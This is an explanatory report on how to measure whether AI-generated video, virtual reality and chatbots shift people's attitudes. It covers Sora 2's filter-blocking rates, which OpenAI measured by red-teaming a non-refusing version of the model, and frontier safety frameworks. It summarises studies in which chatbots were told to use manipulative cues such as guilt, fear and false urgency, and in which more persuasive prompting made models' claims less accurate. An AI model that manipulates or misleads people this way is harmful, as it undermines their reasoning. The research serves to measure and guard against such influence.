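# Measuring how far AI-generated video and virtual reality shift attitudes before release

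## What is being measured, and in which media

Generative video models turn a written description, a picture or an existing clip into new video, usually with speech and sound. World models, as the term is used here, generate an explorable environment frame by frame while a user moves through it. Google released new versions of both in November 2026. A subscriber with no film training can now make realistic footage in minutes.

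Measuring whether AI-generated footage changes what viewers think or feel requires an experiment on people, and is separate from checking whether the footage contains forbidden content. Researchers show the material to some participants, show something else to others, and compare the two groups. Psychologists and political scientists have run experiments like this on human-made film for decades. Most of that work predates AI-generated video, so developers can only infer how it applies to their own material.

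### Five outcomes of one film

Suppose a city council proposes to allow four-storey apartment buildings on streets where only detached houses may stand today. A supporter uses a video model to make a two-minute film about it. The film follows a nurse who cannot afford to live near her hospital, gives a figure for how fast local rents have risen, and ends with the date of the council's vote. A researcher could ask about at least five effects on a viewer:

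- Belief, meaning what the viewer takes to be true. "New apartments will bring rents down in this city."
- Attitude, meaning how favourably the viewer rates an issue, person or policy. "How strongly do you support the proposal, from 0 to 100?"
- Emotion, a felt and usually short-lived state, such as pity for the nurse or anger at the homeowners who object.
- Intention, a plan to act. "I would sign a petition for this."
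- Behaviour, the act itself. The viewer signs, or gives part of her participation fee to the campaign.

Emotions, beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour often don't change together. A viewer can cry over the nurse and leave with the same opinion of the zoning code, or accept that rents would fall and still oppose the plan because of parking. Many people who say they would sign never do. A slider from 0 to 100 is easy to add to a survey, but measuring behaviour requires a choice with real consequences.

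Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, collected both. Their team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had participants rate a topic from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a chatbot. Participants then faced one task that asked for a commitment in principle and another that asked for money. (The team's word for the rating is "belief", though a stance on public policy is an attitude in the vocabulary above.)

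### From ratings to a treatment effect

Asking viewers for their rating before and after the film is not enough to measure the film's effect. If average support rises from 50 to 58, part of the rise may come from a news story that broke the same day, or from viewers thinking about the question twice. Comparing people who chose to watch with people who did not is worse, because anyone who clicks on a housing film probably cared about housing already.

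Random assignment avoids both problems. Each participant has two possible ratings, one after the film and one after the comparison material, but researchers can observe only one of them. If a coin toss decides who sees which, the groups are alike on average beforehand, even in ways that no questionnaire covers. The comparison group's average is then an estimate of how the film's viewers would have answered without the film. If the gap between the groups is larger than chance would produce, the difference in what they saw caused it.

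The calculation is a subtraction:

treatment effect = average rating in the film group − average rating in the comparison group

If both groups start at 50 and the film group ends at 58 while the comparison group ends at 53, the treatment effect is 5 points. The other 3 points of the film group's rise would have happened anyway. The film could produce an average effect of 5 by moving every viewer 5 points, or by moving one viewer in ten 50 points and the rest not at all. The difference matters to a developer worried about a susceptible minority.

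A treatment effect is the difference in outcomes between two conditions, so it depends on the control as well as the treatment. An active control for a film about housing might be a two-minute film about gardening, which takes similar time and effort but doesn't argue about housing. The difference is then the whole effect of the housing film. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that favoured one side, so the difference is only what a conversation adds to one-sided reading.

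Randomisation also doesn't remove the familiar problem of some participants giving the answers they think the researcher wants. People who have just watched a film in favour of apartments can guess what those answers are.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert points into a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread). With a standard deviation of 25 points, a 5-point effect is 5 / 25 = 0.2. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average viewer of the film then rates higher than about 58% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the film had no effect. Ratings of political issues often cluster at 0 and 100, so this percentage is a rough estimate.

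The choice of divisor calls for some caution because it can change the standardized effect even when the film is the same. If a study recruits only people with moderate views, so that the standard deviation falls to 15 points, the same 5-point shift becomes 0.33. Some researchers instead divide by the standard deviation of the changes in people's ratings. If ratings before and after correlate at 0.8, that standard deviation is about 16 points, and a 5-point shift becomes roughly 0.32. Reporting the result in points, with the standard deviation next to it, lets readers do the conversion themselves.

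### Persuasion, manipulation and harm

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues, building on a taxonomy by El-Sayed and colleagues, define manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, the deliberate planting of false beliefs, is a form of manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they hold up when the listener examines them.

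A treatment effect cannot distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation. If one version of the housing film gave the correct rent figure and another showed an eviction that never took place, both could move support by 5 points. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this limit by calling their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy", because people's ratings may move in response to honest arguments as well as manipulative ones.

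A shift in attitude also does not show that anyone is worse off. A viewer who changes her mind after learning that rents have doubled has arguably benefited. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the attempt to undermine someone's reasoning, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm requires that the attempt succeeds and that the new belief or behaviour goes against the person's own interests. A researcher would struggle to establish outcome harm in a zoning vote, because residents' interests conflict and nobody knows for certain what rents will do.

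Efficacy (how much people change) and propensity (how often the model produces manipulative cues) are proxies for different harms. Counting cues is much cheaper than recruiting viewers, and if the counts predicted the change, a developer could skip the human experiment. Akbulut and colleagues tested a text model and found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. They report no comparable result for video, but their finding is a reason to distrust any plan to score generated films for manipulative content and infer the effect on audiences from the score.

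The definition is also harder to apply to film than to text. Music, lighting and a sympathetic face influence viewers without giving them reasons, and honest documentaries use all three. A strict reading of "bypassing reason" would rule out most films, while a lenient one would allow a film that relies only on a crying child to persuade. It seems more workable to record specific features that reviewers can agree on, such as an invented event or a false statistic, and to keep that record separate from the attitude measure.

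### Immersion, presence and transportation

Three terms describe how deeply a medium or a story draws someone in, and writers often mix them up.

Immersion is a set of technical properties, such as the width of the picture, whether the view turns with the viewer's head, and whether each eye receives its own image. An engineer can list these properties without testing any viewers.

Presence is a person's feeling of being inside the environment that the equipment displays, so two people wearing identical headsets can feel it to different degrees.

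Narrative transportation is absorption in a story through attention, mental imagery and feeling. A paperback can produce a lot of it without any immersion.

An increase in one measure does not guarantee an increase in another. A headset version of the housing film might make viewers feel that they are standing in the nurse's kitchen, but also lead them to look around the room while she explains her rent.

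### What the systems can produce in late 2026

The least immersive medium is the short clip on an ordinary screen. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, describes a model that makes clips of 3 to 15 seconds with lip-synced dialogue, up from a maximum of 10 seconds in the previous version. Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, announced a 30% price cut along with the longer clips. Google DeepMind gives 720p as the standard resolution and lets users extend a clip into a longer story. At 15 seconds per clip, the two-minute housing film would take at least eight clips, and the nurse has to look like the same woman in all of them. Google promises that the new version will be better at keeping characters consistent.

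The editing tools matter as much as the length of the video. According to Oberoi, users can change one part of a video at each turn and leave the rest unchanged, and Google advertises this as a way to make variants for different audiences. A campaigner could change the nurse's age or accent for each neighbourhood, and a researcher could change one feature while holding the others constant.

Google has competitors in this market. A news item listed beside gen-ai.news' *Google Opens Genie 4 World Model to Developers via Gemini API* (2026) describes LTX-Video 2.5 as a leading open video model, which outside teams can run on rented chips.

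A talking avatar is a generated person who speaks to the viewer. On a flat screen it is, strictly speaking, no more immersive than any other clip, but it adds a social element through a face, a voice, and the impression that someone is addressing you. Gemini Omni has an avatar feature, but *Introducing Gemini Omni* reports that Google held back speech editing for existing videos while it tested how to offer it responsibly. The obvious worry is that someone could use such editing to make a real council member appear to say things they never said.

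World models also give users control over what they see. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* presents a system that generates photorealistic places in real time, with sound and characters who can speak to the user. The user can type a change, such as new weather or another character, and watch it happen. Rivas and Kumar (2026), in *Genie 4 is now available*, announced access for subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan on November 18, and Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026) announced access for developers a day later.

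Sessions are short. gen-ai.news' *Google's next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) puts the maximum at roughly two minutes, while Google DeepMind promises "a few minutes". 凤凰网科技's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws partly on Google's developer guide, lists 720p video at 24 frames a second, stereo sound, and a cost of about $6.05 a minute. At that price, a two-minute visit to the nurse's street would cost about $12 per participant. The highest of the three paid tiers in that report allows ten sessions at once.

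No two participants see the same thing, which is a problem for experimenters. Each participant steers, and the model generates the scene as they move. Google DeepMind warns that objects and details can drift as a session runs on, that the model does not reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, and that legible text often appears only if the user's description included it. 凤凰网科技 adds that nobody can reopen a world once its session ends. Researchers therefore need to record the screen to know what a participant saw.

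ByteDance may soon compete with Google in this area too. Hayden (2026), in *TikTok Parent Reportedly Building AI Model to Rival Google's Genie*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was preparing a model for real-time spatial video.

Headset virtual reality is the most immersive of the four media, but the developer release of Genie 4 is not suited to it. The model outputs one flat widescreen picture, while a headset needs a separate view for each eye that follows every turn of the head. Consumer headsets typically redraw the image at least 72 times a second, and designers aim for a delay of around 20 milliseconds between a head movement and the new picture. Genie 4 takes 200 to 500 milliseconds to respond to a key press on a fast connection, according to 凤凰网科技.

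Some generated places do work in a headset. Marble, a system from the 3D world generation company World Labs, produces a persistent 3D scene instead of generating frames in real time. According to World Labs' *Generating Bigger and Better Worlds* (2025), users can explore these scenes with no time limit and no morphing. The VR news site UploadVR opened a Marble scene in the browsers of two headsets, the Quest 3 and the Apple Vision Pro, and judged the quality noticeably below that of Meta's Hyperscape and Varjo's Teleport, which reconstruct real rooms from scans. A scene like this could serve as the nurse's kitchen, but her story would have to come from another source.

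Laboratory systems are narrowing the gap in two ways. *Generated Reality* (2026) describes a video world model that responds to the tracked position of the user's head and hand joints; existing models, it argues, accept only coarse controls such as text or a keyboard. In user tests, people performed tasks better and felt more in control with this model than with the comparison systems. *EPIC* (2026) deals with recorded 360-degree video. Its generator first makes a pair of views that is correct only for someone facing one way, then estimates depth and redraws both views to be correct in every direction, and finally sharpens them to 4K.

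To show the housing film in a headset today, a developer would most likely have to generate it in advance, as a 360-degree video or a fixed 3D scene. The film would then lack the live steering that distinguishes world models.

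## What developers test now and what the rules ask

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a short safety document, which OpenAI calls a system card and Google DeepMind calls a model card. The cards for the video models Sora 2, from OpenAI, and Gemini Omni Flash, from Google DeepMind, describe how the companies looked for forbidden content and tried to block it. Neither card reports an experiment on whether the videos change what viewers think or feel.

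### How OpenAI tested Sora 2

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) is the more detailed of the two. Sora 2 generates video with synchronised sound, and OpenAI launched it with an app for sharing the results. The card treats political persuasion as one kind of forbidden content, next to nudity, gore and extremism. OpenAI tested for all of them in the same way:

1. Red teamers, who attack a product in order to find its weak points, supplied prompts meant to produce forbidden videos. OpenAI collected thousands of these and sorted them by use case and policy area.
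2. OpenAI ran each prompt through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, meaning a version that does not refuse requests. This gave the filters something to catch.
3. OpenAI graded the results and turned them into an automated evaluation.
4. The public product's filters scanned the video frames, captions and audio transcripts, and OpenAI counted how often they made the right decision.

For each category, OpenAI reports the share of unsafe output that the filters blocked and the share of harmless output that they let through.

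| Category | Unsafe output blocked | Harmless output let through |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| "Violative political persuasion" | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

The filters would miss about 45 of every 1,000 political videos that broke the rules and wrongly block about 13 of every 1,000 harmless ones. Making a filter stricter usually means it misses fewer unsafe videos but blocks more harmless ones. The self-harm filter looks strict because it missed only 0.3% of unsafe videos but blocked 5.4% of harmless ones. The political filter looks more lenient. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid suppressing ordinary political speech, or rule-breaking political videos may be harder to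 recognise.

The small differences in the table don't mean much, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of videos in each category. With 500 rule-breaking political videos, for example, the margin of error on 95.52% would be nearly 2 percentage points either way, which is larger than the gap between the figures for political persuasion and violence.

A determined user can also try more than once, so a 95.52% blocking rate doesn't mean that 95.52% of people who want a forbidden video will fail to get one. If each attempt had an independent 4.48% chance of getting past the filter, 15 attempts would give about a 50% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that blocks one version of a video will probably block a similar one. OpenAI also screens prompts before generating anything and penalises accounts that break the rules.

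### What a blocking rate leaves out

The rates from this procedure measure how well the filters apply OpenAI's content policy. No audience takes part, so the procedure doesn't measure a treatment effect, which is how much people change after watching.

OpenAI's card doesn't define "violative political persuasion", but the housing film from the previous section could easily count as harmless, because it is about a nurse and her rent, gives a correct figure and includes no real people. If it does, letting it through is a correct decision in the third column of the table, whether the film moves viewers by 0 points or by 20. The filter could also score a success by blocking a video too crude to persuade anyone.

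The total influence of forbidden videos depends on how many get through, how many people watch each one, and how much each viewer's attitudes shift. A blocking rate helps estimate only the first. If 45 videos get past the filter, the blocking rate is the same whether nobody watches them or one of them reaches two million people.

The videos that a filter misses may also differ from the ones it catches. They could be subtler and therefore more persuasive, or so muddled that neither the filter nor a viewer can identify their message. A developer could compare their effects by showing samples of blocked and missed videos to separate groups of participants.

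Filters are still useful. A developer has good reason to block a council member's fabricated confession without first measuring how many voters it would fool. Filters can also check every video, which no experiment could do. But OpenAI acknowledges that some deceptive content depends on context and is hard for classifiers to detect. For those cases, it relies partly on metadata and a visible moving watermark to show the video's origin. The card has no data on whether viewers discount a video that carries a watermark.

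OpenAI also restricted what users could make. At launch, Sora 2 didn't accept videos as input, didn't generate public figures from text, and blocked videos of real people unless they had consented through a special feature. Six months later, OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) announced that users could animate photos of family and friends after attesting that they had permission. An experiment on the launch version couldn't have tested such videos, so a developer that measures effects would need to repeat its experiments when it relaxes a restriction.

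OpenAI has since withdrawn Sora. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website closed on April 26, 2026, and the company set September 24 as the closing date for the API, which let other developers' software use the model. Microsoft also offered Sora 2 through its Azure cloud service. Alex (2026), a customer posting on Microsoft's support forum in May, had received a notice that it would be retired in early June, despite Microsoft's earlier promise of six more months. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was planning to bring Sora back.

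### Gemini Omni Flash and Genie 4

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), published in May, gives no safety figures at all. It lists four kinds of checks:

- automated and human evaluations during and after training
- red teaming by specialists from outside the development team
- automated red teaming, which searches for failures on a larger scale
- ethics and safety reviews before release

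The stated purpose of the human evaluations is to monitor the model's progress and performance. A person's rating of whether a clip is realistic or breaks a rule doesn't measure their attitude to the clip's subject.

Google DeepMind says it looked at deliberate misuse and at failures during ordinary use. Its safeguards include production filters and SynthID, an invisible watermark. A persuasive film is hard to classify as either misuse or failure. If a campaigner asks for a moving two-minute film about rents and gets one, nobody has attacked the model and it hasn't failed.

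The card also says that Google DeepMind restricts editing speech in existing videos. To inform this cautious decision, researchers could show participants an original speech and an altered one, then measure how many believe the altered version and whether a label reduces that number.

Less is public about Genie 4, Google's world model. No model card was easy to find in early December 2026, although Google DeepMind may have published one. In late October, Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that only selected testers could use it. By November 18, Google had begun opening it to subscribers, according to gen-ai.news. Three weeks is enough time to run an online experiment on a few prepared worlds, if the researchers have already written the questionnaires and obtained ethical approval.

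### Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation

Besides cards for individual models, the large developers publish safety frameworks that set out which capabilities would be dangerous enough to call for extra safeguards and how the company will look for them. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* dates the first version of the company's framework to May 2024. Sixteen months later, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a "critical capability level" for manipulation, a level at which a model without additional safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A company representative told Axios that Google DeepMind had developed new evaluations, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

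The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* labels its capability level for manipulation "exploratory" and warns that the level may change substantially. A model reaches the level if its manipulative capabilities enable it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen "over the course of interactions with the model" and reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

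Most of these phrases would be hard to apply to a generated film, especially "interactions with the model". The campaigner who makes the housing film interacts with the video model, but the residents who watch it do not. On a literal reading, a film could change the minds of a million viewers without counting towards the threshold. King (2026) supports that reading in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, which describes the level as concerned with "direct human-AI interactions".

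A world model fits the wording better, because someone who walks through a Genie 4 street and talks to the nurse is interacting with the model, which generates the scene in response. A live avatar that answers questions would also fit.

The word "additional" also affects how one would design a test. Google DeepMind explains in a footnote that it means additional to a baseline without generative AI. Campaigns could already hire a film crew, so the housing film should be compared with a conventional film on the same subject. Comparing it with no film would overstate what the model adds. But a generated film might be no more persuasive than a conventional one and still do more harm, because a campaign could afford to make 500 versions of it. An experiment on single films would not measure that harm.

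The framework gives no number for "severe scale". In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower tier, "tracked capability levels", for risks that are significant but not severe. It defined these levels for weapons of mass destruction and for AI research and misalignment but not for manipulation, though it may add more. A video model that reliably moved opinion on local zoning by 5 points would probably fall far below the framework's only threshold for manipulation.

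It is also unclear which products the framework covers. It applies to "frontier AI models" and does not exclude video. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model against its thresholds before the first external release, but may skip this for low-risk releases, such as one to a small group of trusted testers. It may also run lighter checks on non-frontier models.

The company does assess its general-purpose models for manipulation. King describes studies with more than 10,000 participants as the foundation for testing models such as Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to harmful manipulation, including a section on independent external testing. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, the framework addresses outcome harms rather than process harms, which suggests testing through experiments on people.

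The Gemini Omni Flash card links to the Gemini 3 Pro report when describing the company's general approach to safety, but doesn't report a manipulation assessment of its own. King names audio, video and image "inputs" as the next subject of the company's research on manipulation. "Inputs" might mean video that a user shows the model or video that the model shows a user, and we would learn much about generated films only from research on the second.

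### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI went in the other direction. Its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, made persuasion one of four risks that the company would track and grade before releasing a model. OpenAI removed persuasion from that list in April 2025, and iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that the company would no longer assess models for persuasion risks before release. OpenAI planned to handle the problem through its usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. The Sora 2 card, published five months later, is consistent with that choice. It tests whether OpenAI can enforce a rule about political content but doesn't measure how persuasive the content is.

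One argument for OpenAI's decision is that persuasion rarely causes sudden, irreversible harm in the way a biological weapon could, and a company can ban an account once it discovers a covert campaign. A ban works less well if the persuasive material is a video, because the user can download it and post it elsewhere, and closing the account doesn't remove those copies.

OpenAI had also shown that a developer can measure effects on an audience. Its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a model that can speak, reported a study with more than 3,800 participants. Audio clips from the model shifted political opinions 78% as much as clips recorded by humans, and little of the effect remained after a week. The study tested only audio, but the same design would work for video.

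Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, took a third position. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company recognised that highly persuasive models could be risky but left persuasion out of its commitments because it considered the capability too poorly understood. Claude does not generate video, so the policy is relevant here mainly because it shows that developers disagree. Within a year, one large company had added a threshold for manipulation, another had dropped persuasion from its framework, and Anthropic had declined to set a threshold.

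### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans certain kinds of manipulation outright. Article 5 has applied since February 2, 2025, and a company that breaches it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulation has several conditions, and a regulator would have to establish all of them:

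- The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

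The article covers effects as well as aims, so an experiment could serve as evidence. If 12% of the film group signed a petition and 7% of the comparison group did, about five people in every hundred made a decision they would not otherwise have made. An attitude rating alone would be weaker evidence, since the article is about behaviour and decisions. Neither measure would prove that the film impaired anyone's reasoning or that signing a petition about apartments harmed them. Most political films, even quite misleading ones, would probably fall outside the ban because they do not cause significant harm.

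Article 5 isn't limited to chatbots, so it can cover a stand-alone video generator. It is harder to say who has "used" the manipulative technique when a company supplies the generator, a campaigner writes the script and a social network distributes the film. The campaigner is the obvious target for enforcement. A case against the developer would be easier if the product itself selected the technique, as a live avatar might.

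Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, gives virtual reality as an example of a technology that could make manipulation easier, because it allows more control over what a person sees and hears. The recital helps with interpreting Article 5 but creates no separate duty for headset makers. A virtual world that an AI system generates live would be a natural candidate for the ban. A 360-degree film with a fixed script would raise the same problem of responsibility as a film on a phone.

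Article 5 doesn't require developers to test anything before release. The closest requirement is in the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's powers to enforce them date from August 2026. Developers must evaluate models that pose "systemic risk" and reduce those risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance, and Google and OpenAI have signed it. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that signatories must always consider, including harmful manipulation.

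The Code describes this risk as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions. It particularly emphasises multi-turn conversations, but its description is broad enough to cover a film with a different version for each neighbourhood. Signatories agree to run evaluations in the modalities relevant to the risk, which for a video model would presumably include video. Developers can choose their methods, and the Code lists studies with human participants as one option.

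The computing power used to train a video generator largely determines whether these rules bind its maker. The Commission's guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, so a large video generator could qualify. The duties on manipulation apply only to general-purpose models classed as posing systemic risk. A model is presumed to pose that risk above 10²⁵ operations, although the Commission can also designate smaller models. Neither the Sora 2 card nor the Gemini Omni Flash card gives a figure for training compute, so a reader cannot tell from them whether either model exceeds that threshold.

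### Other laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It defines these by large-scale deaths, injuries and property damage from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, so a change in public opinion doesn't count.

China comes closer to regulating influence on the public. Its rules on synthetic media and generative AI require a security assessment for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The assessment covers matters such as staffing, identity checks, record-keeping and the handling of illegal content, but providers don't have to measure whether opinions change.

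The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring companies to study effects before a launch. It requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks to civic debate, elections and mental well-being every year, and also before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. YouTube is one of these platforms, and the Gemini Omni Flash card lists it among the places where people can use the model. Google may therefore have to consider how generated video affects public debate on YouTube, however much compute was used to train the model. But the Act lets platforms choose their method, so Google could respond with a written analysis without showing any clips to a test audience.

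## The experiment used for text models

A developer that wants to try generated films on a test audience can adapt a method already used for text chatbots. Since late 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI) and several universities have run versions of the same experiment with tens of thousands of people. A chatbot tries to change each participant's mind about a policy, a candidate, an investment or a health product, and the researchers measure how far it succeeds.

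### The procedure

If the supporter of the apartment proposal used a chatbot instead of a film, a test of that chatbot would have six steps:

1. Baseline rating. Each participant rates their support for the proposal from 0 to 100.
2. Random assignment. Software assigns the participant to the persuasive chatbot or to a comparison condition.
3. Exposure. The participant chats with the chatbot, which has hidden instructions to raise support for the proposal.
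4. Second rating. The participant answers the same question again.
5. Behavioural task. The researchers offer a chance to act, such as signing a petition or giving away part of a bonus.
6. Debrief. The researchers explain what the chatbot was trying to do and which parts of the study they made up.

Random assignment works without a baseline rating, but researchers collect one because people's opinions differ from each other far more than a chatbot changes them, and adjusting for each person's starting point removes much of that variation. The rating also shows who was opposed at the start. However, a participant who has just rated their opinion knows what the study is about and may want to look consistent.

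Other teams can keep the procedure and change one part. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a test with 1,500 people in the UK. The test reused the issues and persuasion prompt from an earlier study and added on-screen disclosures. Telling participants that the chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some participants read a warning before the same kind of chat. A developer could test a label on an AI-generated film in the same way.

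### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues ran the procedure nine times, once for each combination of three topics (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). They tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in all.

About a third of the participants read six cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted for at least five exchanges with the model, which had one of two sets of hidden instructions. The "explicit steering" instructions told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. The "non-explicit steering" instructions gave it a side to argue for and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

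The behavioural tasks varied by topic. In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a civic non-profit. The researchers had invented the non-profit, so they barred participants from leaving the browser window to look it up. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a real-looking bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two fictitious supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The debrief included a video and a compulsory quiz, so that nobody would leave believing in the supplements.

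The researchers sorted people by where they started rather than averaging the ratings. A participant who opposed the model's side counted as a "flip" if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. A participant who already leaned towards that side counted as "strengthened" if they covered at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for instance by moving from 60 to 80. These categories are easy to explain but discard information, since a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip while a move from 10 to 49 isn't counted.

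Akbulut and colleagues reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In the policy studies, 174 of the 553 card readers who could flip did so, which gives odds of 174 / 379 = 0.46. With the non-explicitly steered chatbot, 232 of 508 flipped, which gives odds of 232 / 276 = 0.84. The odds ratio is 0.84 / 0.46, or about 1.83. The share who flipped rose from 31% to 46%, which is about one and a half times as many, so an odds ratio of 1.83 doesn't mean people were nearly twice as likely to flip.

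The table gives the odds ratio for explicit steering, then for non-explicit steering. A value of 1 means the chatbot did no better than the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Flipped belief | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle (petition or advice) | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
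| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The chatbot looks much more persuasive than the cards in finance but barely more so in health, and much of that contrast comes from how differently the cards performed. The explicitly steered chatbot strengthened the beliefs of 49% of eligible participants in finance and 59% in health, while the cards did so for 17% and 58%. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards worked well because they looked like reviews from a focus group. A developer could likewise make a film look harmless by comparing it with something unusually persuasive.

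About 40% of participants in the explicit condition and 39% in the non-explicit condition signed a petition for the model's side, compared with 34% of card readers. But participants saw only a petition that matched their own final rating, so those who still disagreed with the model could not sign one for its side. The percentages therefore reflect both changed minds and willingness to act. A film test could separate the two by offering everyone the same petition.

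Every outcome in every subject differed between at least two of the three countries, and India differed most often. Indian participants were more willing to make commitments on health and public policy, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. This is a good reason not to test a film only in the US before releasing it worldwide. It is weaker evidence that chatbots persuade Indians differently, because the researchers pooled people who read cards with people who used chatbots, and Indian participants may simply sign more petitions regardless of what they read.

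### Counting manipulative cues

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity by looking for eight cues in the model's replies: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on other sources, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. An automated judge counted the cues, and agreed with human raters much less on borderline replies than on clear ones.

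In the policy studies, the model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, where it had no instruction to use them. The higher rate made no detectable difference to any of the four policy outcomes. Explicit steering worked better than non-explicit steering for some finance and health outcomes, but the researchers did not count cues in those conversations, so it is unclear whether the cues were responsible.

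Participants were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. No individual cue predicted behaviour. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when participants were already resisting. Researchers would have to assign fear appeals at random to find out whether they backfire. This would be fairly easy with film, because an editor can make two versions that differ in one scene.

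### Information and persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues looked for explanations other than manipulative cues for why chatbots change minds. Their much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), included three experiments with 76,977 participants in the UK, counting people again if they took part more than once. Nineteen language models argued for positions on 707 political issues.

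The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. A basic prompt told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Others asked for stories, appeals to the participant's moral values, or attentive listening before any argument. The most effective instruction, to provide facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points on the 0–100 scale, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Moral appeals and attentive listening moved opinion less than the basic prompt did.

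Hackenburg and colleagues then counted claims that a fact-checker could verify. Strategies that produced more claims also produced larger shifts, about 0.3 points for each extra claim. Personalising the argument added only about 0.4 points. Training a second model to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies added 2.3 points for the open models. A campaigner could do something similar by generating many films and keeping the one that tests best.

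When models made more claims, those claims were often less accurate. Under the information prompt, 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. However, the false claims don't seem to have been what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make facts up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive.

Two other teams have tested the role of facts, with less consistent results. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots campaign for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. In Canada, conversations in favour of Pierre Poilievre raised the share of participants who would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points, but by only 2.5 when the chatbot was told to avoid facts. The same restriction made no clear difference to the vote for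 his opponent, Mark Carney.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) reused the information prompt from the *Science* study on newer models and found that it made some more persuasive and others less. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of participants who agreed with the chatbot rose by 20 percentage points under the information prompt and 17 under a plain one. With GPT-5, it rose by 11 under the information prompt and 20 under the plain one. Chen and colleagues also question tests that tell a chatbot not to use facts, since that instruction may make it worse in other ways.

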